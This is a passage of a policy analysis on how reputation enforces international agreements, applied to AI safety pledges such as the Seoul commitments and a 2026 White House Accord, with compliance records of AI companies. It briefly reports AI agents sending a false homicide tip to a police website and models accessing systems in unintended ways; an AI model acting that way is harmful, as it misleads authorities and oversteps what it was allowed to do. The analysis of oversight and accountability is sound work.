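Investment treaties provide more direct evidence of a loss after a dispute. In a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise to protect each other's investors, who can usually take complaints to international arbitration. Many of these complaints go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Governments have signed nearly 2,700 of these treaties, largely to attract foreign investment. Allee and Peinhardt (2011), in *Contingent Credibility*, argued that whether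 a treaty attracts investment depends on what happens after the government signs it.

The 2008 version of Allee and Peinhardt's paper covered all countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, from 1984 to 2007. It reported that:

- the treaties increased investment only in countries that no investor later took to ICSID;
- governments lost a notable amount of investment when an investor brought a case against them;
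- they lost more if they also lost the case.

The last result best supports the reputational explanation, because a defeat gives other investors better evidence than an accusation does. But it is not conclusive. A financial crisis might both lead a government to seize a company's assets and scare off other investors, who would have left even without a dispute. Other researchers have also struggled to show that the treaties attract investment in the first place.

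Even here, the damage may not extend to a country's whole economy. When a mining company sues a government, other mining companies have more reason to worry than carmakers do. A rival of the company that sued might see an opportunity to take its place.

Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) linked reputation to individual leaders and reported that those who had broken alliance commitments were less likely to form new alliances. This supports Brewster's suggestion that a new leader can make a fresh start. The evidence again comes from within one field, and leaders who abandon an ally may differ in other ways from those who don't; for example, they may need allies less.

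### Evidence that the loss crosses into another field

Downs and Jones wrote in 2002 that the literature contained virtually no examples of a breach in one field jeopardising a state's reputation in every other field. That is evidence against the strongest version of the single-reputation view, but it is little evidence against smaller losses in one or two other fields, which would be easy to miss.

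*Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) tested for such losses directly in a survey experiment. In autumn 2016, 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans read about an imaginary treaty in which South Korea had promised the United States not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some read that an independent monitor had found South Korea in violation of the treaty in its treatment of captured North Korean special forces, while others read that South Korea had kept the treaty. Everyone then read that the two countries were considering a new agreement to protect historical artefacts in wartime. The Americans rated how likely South Korea was to keep the new agreement, and the South Koreans predicted how likely Americans would think that was.

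The violation reduced the Americans' confidence by 23.3 percentage points. It reduced the confidence that South Koreans expected Americans to have by 12.6 points. The two figures are not directly comparable, partly because the questions were in different languages.

The experiment then varied the subject of the new agreement while keeping the violation the same. Americans were 4.7 points more confident about an agreement on artefacts than about another on prisoners, and 10.0 points more confident again about an agreement on tariffs. The study concludes that Americans' pessimism did not easily extend to other fields. One respondent said South Korea would keep the new deal because the treatment of North Korean prisoners was "unrelated".

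The results may support a less segmented view of reputation. The experiment can't show directly how much trust the violation destroyed on trade, because no group read about a South Korea that had kept its word and was now considering a tariff agreement. But if Americans would have trusted a law-abiding South Korea equally on artefacts and on tariffs, the violation reduced their trust by about 23 points on artefacts and about 13 on tariffs. More than half of the loss would then have carried over from the laws of war to trade. If Americans generally expect countries to keep tariff agreements more reliably than agreements about artefacts, the loss on tariffs was larger still. This looks more like Guzman's ripples than a loss confined to one field, although the estimate depends on an untested assumption.

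The South Koreans expected less forgiveness than the Americans showed. They predicted that Americans would be 5.9 points more confident about artefacts than about prisoners, but their predictions for artefacts and tariffs did not differ significantly. One respondent wrote that South Korea had already lost America's trust. International relations scholars have described a similar pattern among political leaders, which Shiping Tang calls the "cult of reputation", in which leaders worry constantly about what others will infer from their conduct but draw few such inferences about anyone else.

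This gap matters for compliance because a government is deterred by the loss it expects. If leaders or voters exaggerate how far a breach will spread, they may keep an agreement whose violation would have done them little harm elsewhere. The fear may fade if governments break agreements and see few consequences. In a possible example from the study, critics warned in 2002 of wide repercussions if President George W. Bush withdrew the American signature from the treaty establishing the International Criminal Court. He withdrew it, and the study found no significant legal repercussions in other fields.

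This single experiment is limited evidence. It surveyed members of the public, who have far less information than governments do when deciding whom to trust. Participants answered immediately after reading about a single violation, whereas outside a survey other news would soon have competed for their attention. The United States and South Korea are also close but unequal allies. Americans may have been inclined to excuse an ally, and South Koreans, who depend on American protection, had special reason to fear losing America's trust. The result might be quite different for two rivals.

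### When a breach looks like a threat

Blandford argues that observers may conclude that a state that breaks an agreement is dangerous rather than unreliable, and that this has much larger consequences.

Blandford thinks the usual account of reputation leaves out how states respond to threats. When one state alarms the others, they form alliances against it, build up their own forces and withhold informal cooperation, such as the use of their airspace or their votes at the United Nations. In the usual account, a state with a bad reputation risks exclusion from later treaties or has to accept worse terms. Those losses alone would be trivial compared with what is at stake in a war. Guzman had reached roughly that conclusion, and doubted that international law had much effect on arms agreements or the conduct of war.

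Blandford thinks a violation of security law makes such a response more likely because it draws attention to what the state has done and suggests that the state no longer accepts limits it had agreed to. It also gives the other states what game theorists call a focal point, an obvious line around which they can coordinate. His historical examples include the Soviet Union's violations of the wartime agreements among the Allies, which he thinks helped cement the American alliance system at the start of the Cold War.

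He also draws on the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, who argued that people tend to attribute an adversary's bad behaviour to its character and its good behaviour to circumstances. If so, a breach by a rival should damage trust more widely than the same breach by a friend. Investors can make finer distinctions because they have good data and can spread their risks, but a government that misjudges a military threat may have no chance to correct the mistake.

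It is hard to tell how much the breach itself adds to other states' alarm. Blandford accepts that building weapons or using force is alarming whether or not it violates an agreement, and governments seldom break arms agreements without doing one or the other. To isolate the effect of the breach, a researcher would have to compare military actions that violated a promise with similar ones that did not. His argument also depends on states still taking the agreement seriously, because otherwise a violation is a poor sign of aggressive intent.

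Even so, this is the most plausible way a breach could affect very different fields. Governments that believe a state is preparing for conflict have a reason to restrict military cooperation, sensitive research and exports all at once. A defence ministry would have no such reason if it believed only that the state was bad at keeping environmental promises.

### What this predicts for AI agreements

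None of these studies is about AI, but they suggest by inference that a state that broke an AI agreement would lose more trust in talks on cyber operations or dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) than in talks on ordinary trade.

Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding that humans should remain involved in military decisions that use AI. The main temptation to break it would be the fear of falling behind a military rival. The same fear would tempt a government to break a promise not to attack another country's power grid with cyber weapons, or to divert chips bought for civilian use to its armed forces. These promises are also hard for outsiders to check, so a government caught hiding one violation would be suspected of hiding others. By contrast, the pressure to break a tariff agreement on cars or soybeans usually comes from unemployment and elections.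 Under Downs and Jones's first condition, the reputational damage should therefore reach cyber and dual-use agreements well before ordinary trade agreements.

The second condition limits the damage further. China and the United States probably value their new AI dialogue less than avoiding a nuclear war, so if one stopped attending, the other would learn little about how it would act in a nuclear crisis. A secret violation of a demanding AI treaty that both sides valued highly would reveal much more.

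The threat argument supports the same conclusion. A government that failed to publish a promised report on AI safety would look careless at worst. If it secretly gave an AI system control over weapons after promising not to, its rivals might well see that as preparation for war and respond in every field that affects their security.

The prediction is less certain for AI for two reasons. First, governments have so little history of AI agreements that observers may judge them as they would judge a new state, on whatever other evidence is available. In the early years, a government's record on cyber promises could affect how far others trust it on AI at least as much as its record on AI affects how far they trust it on cyber. Second, leadership changes matter. Other governments might blame an American breach on one president and expect the next to behave differently. They would have less reason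 to expect a change in China, where Xi has led the Communist Party since 2012.

A government might still respond to a breach of an AI agreement by raising tariffs on ordinary goods. But it would have little reason to think that a country which had misused military AI would also break a trade agreement on soybeans. By Downs and Jones's test, such tariffs would look like coercion, while restrictions on advanced chips could well reflect a loss of trust.

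## Can a vague, voluntary pledge put a reputation at stake?

Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. It is not a treaty, but either government could still lose trust by breaking it. But others would first have to recognise the breach, and "humans involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or that an official approved the weapon years earlier.

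For reputation, the loose wording of AI pledges is probably a bigger weakness than the lack of court enforcement that critics often object to.

### Legal force and precision

A promise has legal force if the law requires whoever made it to keep it. It is precise if people who know the facts would agree on whether its maker has kept it. Either property can exist without the other:

| | Precise | Vague |
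| --- | --- | --- |
| **Legally binding** | A loan contract that gives the amount and date of each payment | A treaty clause whose meaning governments dispute |
| **Not legally binding** | A pledge to publish a document before a particular summit | A pledge to have "robust" controls |

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, shows how vague a binding promise can be. Each state owes its obligations to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". *Self-Presentation in International Law* (Zimmermann 2025) describes a long dispute over the word "and". The treaty does not cover what a government does abroad if both conditions must hold, but it may if either is enough. The UN Human Rights Committee and the International Court of Justice have accepted that the treaty can apply abroad, while the United States has long opposed this. Observers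 could therefore agree on every fact about an American prison overseas and still disagree about whether the United States had broken its promise.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), sort international rules by obligation, precision and delegation (giving a court or other third party authority to interpret and apply the rules). Hard law is strong on all three. They call a rule soft if it is weaker on any of them, so their "soft law" includes binding treaties with loose wording.

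Delegation can make up for a lack of precision, because a vague law becomes clearer as courts decide cases. No court has the job of deciding what the White House Accord requires, so its wording will stay vague unless the signatories tighten it themselves.

Legal form can still affect how much reputation is at stake. Charles Lipson, in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), treats a treaty as a conspicuous way for a state to stake its reputation on keeping a promise. An informal agreement is also a promise, but the state stakes less on it. Guzman takes a similar view in his 2008 book. Morse and Pratt (2019), in *Compliance and Contestation*, quote his description of a legal agreement as a "maximal pledge of reputation" and explain that states choose the legal form partly to adjust how much a breach would hurt them.

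Governments sometimes keep promises that have no legal form. In October 1962 the Kennedy administration assured the Soviet Union that it would remove American missiles from Turkey, as part of the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis. It signed nothing and insisted on secrecy, and the missiles were gone by the following spring. The promise was precise, and the Soviet Union, the only audience that mattered, could check whether it was kept. The case is weak evidence that concern for reputation makes governments keep their promises, though, because the missiles were obsolete and Kennedy gave up little by removing them.

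### What vagueness does to the calculation

Suppose the 100 companies from the worked example, 60 of them reliable, make a vague promise instead of a clear one. Observers will now often misjudge who has kept it. If reliable companies appear to break the promise 40% of the time and unreliable ones 50%, there will be 24 apparent breaches by reliable companies and 20 by unreliable ones. An observer who sees an apparent breach should lower the probability that the company is reliable from 0.60 to 24/44, or about 0.55. A breach of the clear promise lowered it to 0.13.

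With V at 5 and δ at 0.9, the company loses about 2.5 instead of 21, so it would break the vague promise for a gain of 10 even if everyone were certain to see what it did.

Even 2.5 overstates the deterrent, because a company that keeps its promise may still be accused of breaking it. Suppose the true rates of breach are still 5% for reliable companies and 50% for unreliable ones. The apparent rates of 40% and 50% then imply that observers recognise a real breach about 61% of the time and accuse a company that kept its promise about 39% of the time. Breaking the promise therefore raises a company's chance of being accused by only 22 percentage points.

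A company that escapes accusation also gains a little trust, since observers' belief in it rises to 0.64. Counting both effects, avoiding an accusation is worth about 4.4 to a company, and 22% of that is about 1. The equivalent figure for the clear promise is about 27 if partners always learned whether the company had kept it.

Observers can learn more from a series of apparent breaches than from one. Each apparent breach of the vague promise multiplies the odds that the company is reliable by 0.8 (40% divided by 50%), whereas a breach of the clear promise multiplies them by 0.1. About ten apparent breaches of the vague promise would therefore damage the company's reputation as much as one breach of the clear promise, provided observers' mistakes are independent. If observers misread the wording in the same way every time, they would learn less from the ten breaches.

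The figures are again invented, but the reasoning applies generally. How much an observer learns depends on how much more often unreliable actors appear to break the promise than reliable ones do. Making the promise legally binding affects this only if it changes how often either group appears to break it, for example by making reliable companies more careful.

### Why states may want less at stake

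Lipson gives several reasons for keeping an agreement informal. Governments can reach it quickly, avoid a fight over ratification, keep it out of public view and revise it easily when circumstances change. Abbott and Snidal add that softer rules can suit governments that don't yet know how a rule will work out. These reasons apply quite well to AI, since a precise rule about how developers must test their models could be out of date within a year.

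Guzman and Timothy Meyer offer a less obvious reason in *International Soft Law* (2010). When a court orders a company to pay damages, the victim receives the money, but nobody receives the reputation a state loses by breaking a promise. The state and its potential partners both miss out on later agreements that would have benefited them. Putting more reputation at stake prevents some breaches, but it makes this loss larger when a state breaks its promise anyway.

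Suppose 100 states make the same promise. If a violator loses 2.5 for a breach, 30 of them break it, and if a violator loses 21, only 20 do. The total loss to violators rises from 75 to 420. The larger stake is worthwhile only if each of the ten breaches it prevents would have done net harm of more than 34.5.

By this reasoning, a promise about testing models for dangerous capabilities should have a large stake behind it because a breach could do enormous harm, while a promise about the format of a company's safety reports needs only a small one.

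A company also has good reason to prefer a vague promise if it doubts it will keep its word. If reliable companies could easily promise something precise, observers would have some reason to distrust those that didn't. Observers can learn little about a company's reliability from a text that every company signs in the same form, but they can look at what each company promises beyond it.

### How the accused use ambiguity

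A breach harms a state only if others hear of it, blame the state, expect worse from it and act on that expectation. Morse and Pratt describe how an accused government can try to interrupt this process at several points.

Its first aim is to avoid responsibility, and one way to do this is to claim to be the victim of an unfair accuser. When the World Anti-Doping Agency accused Russia of running a state doping programme in 2015, Russian officials called the charges "baseless" and said that the agency's chairman had overstepped his authority.

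The other way is to accept the facts but deny any intention to break the rules. In December 2001 Sweden extradited two asylum seekers to Egypt, where they were repeatedly tortured. When the UN Human Rights Committee found that Sweden had violated its treaty obligations, the government largely accepted the findings but mostly blamed Egypt. It said that it had obtained Egyptian assurances and that its officials had visited the men in custody. Kyrgyzstan, which sent asylum seekers back to Uzbekistan in 2006, argued that its commitments to a regional security organisation had required it to do so.

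If observers still hold the state responsible, it tries to influence what they expect it to do next. It can play down the breach by calling it harmless or blaming exceptional circumstances. Or it can apologise and recommit to the rules, perhaps by compensating victims or improving its procedures. Because recommitting is more burdensome, Morse and Pratt expect governments to do it mainly when the breach has become a serious political problem at home.

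These tactics affect different parts of the calculation. Attacking the accuser has the same effect as lowering p, because partners who disbelieve a report have not learned of a breach. A government that pleads an accident claims that a reliable state would have done the same, which moves the 5% figure for reliable actors towards the 50% for unreliable ones. If a government persuades observers that the case was special, the damage spreads to fewer agreements, which makes V smaller.

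A vague promise allows an easier defence, because the accused can say that the promise never covered the conduct in question. The ban on torture is clear enough that Sweden had to explain itself. But a company criticised for weak safety monitoring could reply that it considered its monitoring robust, and its critics would have no agreed definition to cite against it.

Morse and Pratt also identify some limits on excuses. A state that benefits from a regime will hesitate to attack the regime's monitoring body, so they expect the state to plead an accident instead. Similarly, AI companies that prefer self-regulation to legislation have some reason not to discredit their auditors. A bad record also makes excuses less convincing. European governments often defend extraditions by citing improvements in human rights in the receiving country, but Russia and Morocco never did so in the torture complaints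 that Morse and Pratt examined.

They drew the first part of their theory from research on how companies handle public relations crises, so that part should transfer fairly easily to AI developers. But their case studies cover two democracies, Sweden and Israel, and accusations about torture. The cases illustrate the tactics well, but two cases can't establish how often such tactics succeed.

Zimmermann thinks ambiguity has its own risks for reputation. He criticises theories like Guzman's for assuming that everyone knows what a rule means and asking only whether states obey it. When the wording allows several readings, a government reveals something about itself by choosing one.

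In 2010 Harold Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser, considered whether the human rights covenant applied to American conduct abroad. According to Zimmermann, Koh could not find a single correct answer using the usual methods of interpretation. Koh argued that accepting that the covenant applied abroad to some extent would be good for America's international reputation.

By the same logic, a company could damage its reputation by reading "independent auditor" to include a firm run by its chief executive's brother, even if the text didn't rule that out. Zimmermann adds that a state that wants to maintain a certain image must interpret rules consistently, so its earlier readings restrict its later ones. This is a fair correction to the calculation above, in which a company could exploit vague wording without losing anything. But it applies only when the company has to state its reading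 publicly, and a company can avoid doing so until someone accuses it.

### What the main AI pledges require

Some AI pledges contain sentences that nobody could clearly break. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) begins by reaffirming its signatories' "shared interest and common responsibility" in building AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union set themselves the "ambition" of developing shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). A government could take no further action and still claim to have had that ambition.

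The 16 companies at Seoul made more specific promises. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on which AI risks the company measures, at what levels it acts, and what it then does. The framework had to include the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk "intolerable" unless the company could reduce that risk, and the details had to be released before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

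The duty to publish is easy to check, because anyone could see on the day of the French summit which companies had published thresholds. The strictness of the undertaking not to develop or deploy depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself. A cautious developer might stop when a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, while a less cautious one could choose a threshold that no model was likely to reach for years. Even when the threshold is clear, outsiders need the company's test results to know whether a model has crossed it.

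Still, the Seoul text obliges companies to make their own vague promise more precise, which is a considerable strength. Once a developer publishes a threshold, critics can quote it back to the developer.

The White House Accord of September 2026 includes no such duty in its four layers of controls. The agreement is 308 words long, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. It requires "robust internal controls" to monitor models in "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but does not define "robust". The controls must also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways", so whether an action is covered depends on what the company intended.

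The Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

| Subject | Seoul commitments (2024) | Accord as signed (September 2026) | What an outsider could check |
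| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | No such duty in the four layers | Seoul: whether the framework exists and contains thresholds |
| Dangerous models | Do not develop or deploy if risks can't be kept below the company's thresholds | Monitor capabilities; ensure models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | Seoul: little without test results. Accord: break-ins that become public, but not what the company intended |
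| Internal oversight | Maintain accountability and governance frameworks, with sufficient resources | Empower an internal team to check the controls and see that problems are fixed | Whether a team exists, but hardly whether it has enough staff or authority |
| External scrutiny | Use outside testers, among other practices, and be publicly transparent about implementation | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Whether the company names an auditor; its reports go to the board |
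| Board of directors | Nothing specific | Designate an independent committee | Whether the committee exists and who sits on it, if the company says so |
| Deadline | The French summit, for the thresholds | None | Seoul: whether the company was on time |

The Accord's wording leaves room for dispute over what counts as a breach. In October, soon after the signing, Anthropic disclosed that its AI agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, KSL reported. A critic could argue that the agents accessed a technical system in an unintended way, which would breach the Accord. Anthropic could reply that, under the Accord, companies are expected to find and fix problems, and that it had found this one and reported it voluntarily. The agents may also have sent the tip before the company signed.

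The White House responded that notification and remediation were "not optional". The Accord includes remediation, but none of the four layers requires a company to notify the government. The administration was therefore holding Anthropic to a stricter standard than the text does, though it could have had other legal duties in mind. It did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor the companies' implementation.

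In both the Seoul commitments and the Accord, outsiders can most easily check whether something exists, such as a document, team or committee, and the hardest thing to check is whether a model is safe enough. Signatories therefore risk the least reputation on the promises that would do the most harm if broken, which is almost the reverse of what Guzman and Meyer's argument supports.

### The December deadlines

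On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories and set dates for some of these duties. CNA quotes the White House's account, and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds the roadmaps. Besides hiring an auditor and forming an internal team by 31 December, and aiming for a board review by 31 January 2027, the companies are to:

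- announce, by 31 December, a process for putting internal controls in place;
- draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the same date;
- have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January.

These dates make a vague pledge partly checkable. In January a journalist could ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one could not defend itself by disputing what "robust" means.

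A promise to hire an auditor is easy to keep, so meeting that deadline will probably earn a company little trust. Suppose that 1% of reliable companies and 5% of unreliable ones miss the date. Meeting it then raises observers' belief that a company is reliable from 0.60 to only 0.61, while missing it lowers that belief to about 0.23. The deadlines may therefore expose an unusually careless signatory, but they won't help observers much in telling the other signatories apart.

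The remaining duties are less clear. A company whose board committee failed to meet could say it had aimed to meet. The companies will apparently write their own minimum standards, and neither news report mentions a duty to publish them or the auditor's findings. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the US Treasury, told the Associated Press that even outside evaluators can come under undue pressure when a company hires them.

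A change of wording may even have loosened the pledge. The Accord is about models that access systems in "unintended" ways, while the White House's December statement refers to "unexpected" ways. A developer might well expect its model to probe other people's computers during a test without intending it to. The change may just be careless drafting, but a company accused of breaking the pledge could use it in its defense.

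### Does review make people keep their pledges?

Under the Paris climate agreement, each country sets its own target and then submits to a review of its progress. The Accord is moving towards a similar "pledge and review" arrangement, with board committees and auditors as the reviewers. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the idea in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016).

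In one experiment, volunteers played a game in groups. Everyone would benefit if the group put enough money into a common fund, but each player could save money by leaving the others to pay. The players agreed on a target for the group, pledged individual amounts and then decided how much to contribute. Some groups also had a review, in which players judged one another. The review led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but had little effect on how much they contributed.

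If AI companies respond in the same way, a review might increase the number of ambitious promises without making models safer. Counting those promises as a success before seeing how the companies behave would be a mistake.

The experiment tests embarrassment better than it tests reputation as Keohane understood it. The players had no later treaties or contracts to lose by breaking a pledge, whereas a government or AI developer has many. The result therefore doesn't show that review is useless when partners can choose to deal with someone else, though it does suggest that disapproval alone isn't enough.

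The type of review may also matter. Morse and Pratt contrast two bodies that monitor efforts to stop terrorist financing. The UN Security Council relies on states to report on their own laws and discusses only general trends. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, collects detailed information on each country, makes lengthy assessment visits and publishes a list of those with deficient policies. A bank or foreign government can use such a list to decide how to treat a country. The Accord's reports to company boards give outsiders even less to act on than the Security Council's discussions do.

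### The case for vague pledges

Supporters of vague pledges argue that more parties will sign them than would sign precise ones. Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord a start and something "that the whole industry could come to", according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026). A company that would refuse a precise limit on its models may accept a general duty to monitor them, and can then discuss standards with its rivals.

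The AI record gives this argument little support so far. The Seoul commitments were more precise than the Accord, yet 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed them at the summit, while only six American companies signed the Accord. The comparison isn't a fair test, because the White House arranged a signing with a small group of American companies, while the Seoul organizers sought signatories from around the world. But Seoul shows that a fairly precise text can attract many companies, at least when they set the thresholds themselves.

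A better argument is that a public text gives critics something to cite. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, criticised the Accord for lacking the specific guidelines on tests and transparency reports that the Biden-era commitments contained. She could make that comparison only because the earlier commitments, though also voluntary, were public.

Pledges can also become more precise over time. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Tribune. The first deadlines came about nine weeks after the signing. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about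 governing frontier AI unanswered. If the companies publish meaningful standards in January, starting with a loose text will look more reasonable.

A vague pledge might do harm by taking the place of something stricter. After the signing, Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the arrangement "no substitute for hard law" and warned that generations of models were now only weeks apart. If the Accord delays legislation, the delay could easily matter more than the small reputational stake the Accord creates. It is hard to know whether it has caused any delay, because the administration opposed most AI regulation before the companies signed.

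## How well have AI companies kept their safety commitments?

AI companies have had more than three years to keep the first of these promises, which seven of them made to the White House in July 2023. Their record since then falls into four groups:

- **Kept.** When Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every clearly more capable model. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to the change log that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its safety policy.
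- **Broken.** The French developer Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and still had none in June 2026.
- **Not shown either way.** Most signatories of the White House commitments have published nothing about how they protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They may protect them well.
- **Rewritten before it bound.** Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before the promise had forced it to stop.

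Reputation is least effective when companies rewrite their promises. A company usually announces the change, but observers can't easily tell what it shows about the company's reliability. A careful company may revise a policy because it has learned something, while an unreliable one may do so because the promise was about to become burdensome. Most companies reserve the right to make changes, so either can truthfully say that it broke no promise, and nobody finds out whether it would have kept the original one.

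Suppose that in the worked example, 30% of reliable companies and 60% of unreliable ones would weaken a demanding pledge before it took effect. An observer who sees a company do this should lower the probability that it is reliable from 0.60 to 0.43. The company loses about 7.7 as a result, compared with about 21 for an open breach. If it stood to gain 10 either way, it would weaken the pledge but not break it.

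### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the remaining scores and attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

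The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but 17% is the figure that fits their company scores.)

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public proof that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke the commitment. The scores therefore don't show that companies kept about half their commitments. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they had done. A company might also have good reasons not to publish details of its security, since they could help a thief. And some commitments hardly suited the companies that signed them. For example,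 several signatories largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

A company's silence about its security may still be weak evidence that its security is poor. At least one company met each indicator on weight security, and Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that the others could disclose more without endangering themselves. A customer might therefore reasonably wonder why a supplier with good security wouldn't mention it.

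The points that companies earned also need careful interpretation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many did so only because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned a point on protecting children for working with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but this reporting also serves as advertising.

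The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed that September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Good scores, like compliance with the monetary treaty that von Stein studied, may show only that the signers promised what they were going to do anyway. To measure the effect of the promise, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed, and the commitments didn't require anyone to record that.

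### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to judge because the safety frameworks were due on a fixed date, 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter conduct by AI companies, reported that ten of the 16 original signatories had failed to publicly fulfil at least one component of the promise. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

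The ten companies failed in different ways. Meta, one of the ten, had published a framework, which is included in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Mistral had published nothing. A customer judging whether a company keeps its word should probably treat an incomplete document more leniently than a missing one.

Compliance has improved little since then. Four more companies later joined the commitments, bringing the total to 20, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only 12 with published policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also counted 12 in December 2025, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, as did Williams and Freund in early 2026, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At least 11 of the 12 were already on METR's list in the spring of 2025, so hardly any company that missed the deadline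 has caught up. The count is slightly harsh because it excludes similar documents from IBM and Samsung, which METR (2025) mentions only in a footnote.

The clearest broken promises on record are those of Mistral and China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that neither had published a framework by June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

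### Three disputed cases

Other accusations depend on how one reads the promise.

**xAI's framework.** xAI published a draft on the day of the Seoul deadline, but it covered only future models that xAI was not yet developing. The company said it would release a revised version within three months, missed that date in May 2025, and published a full framework in August. It therefore missed both the Seoul deadline and its own, but later did most of what it had promised. It is less clear whether the framework satisfies the Seoul text, which required signatories to explain what they would do when a model reached a threshold. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects its thresholds to decisions about releasing models.

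Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Under the 2023 commitments, companies were to publish such reports for all significant new public releases. Google called the March version experimental, implying that it did not yet have to publish one. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Seoul promises set a deadline in days, so Google has a defence, but a weak one, because people were already using the model and a safety report is most useful before they start.

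In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and as a precaution treated it as "High" risk for cyberattacks under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

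The accusation against OpenAI is the most serious of the three because it concerns a safeguard, while the other two concern documents. It is also the hardest for outsiders to settle, because it depends partly on OpenAI's own judgement of how independently its model could work. Whether a customer saw a breach or a drafting error would probably depend on how much they already trusted OpenAI.

### The 2026 safety index

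The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

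| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Signed at Seoul? | Published safety framework? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
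| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Yes | No |

The grades reflect experts' opinions of how safely a company behaves, not whether it keeps its promises. DeepSeek received a failing grade without having promised anything at Seoul. A company that had promised very little could keep every promise and still get a D.

The institute's views may have affected the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. A company that disagrees with that policy loses credit regardless of its record.

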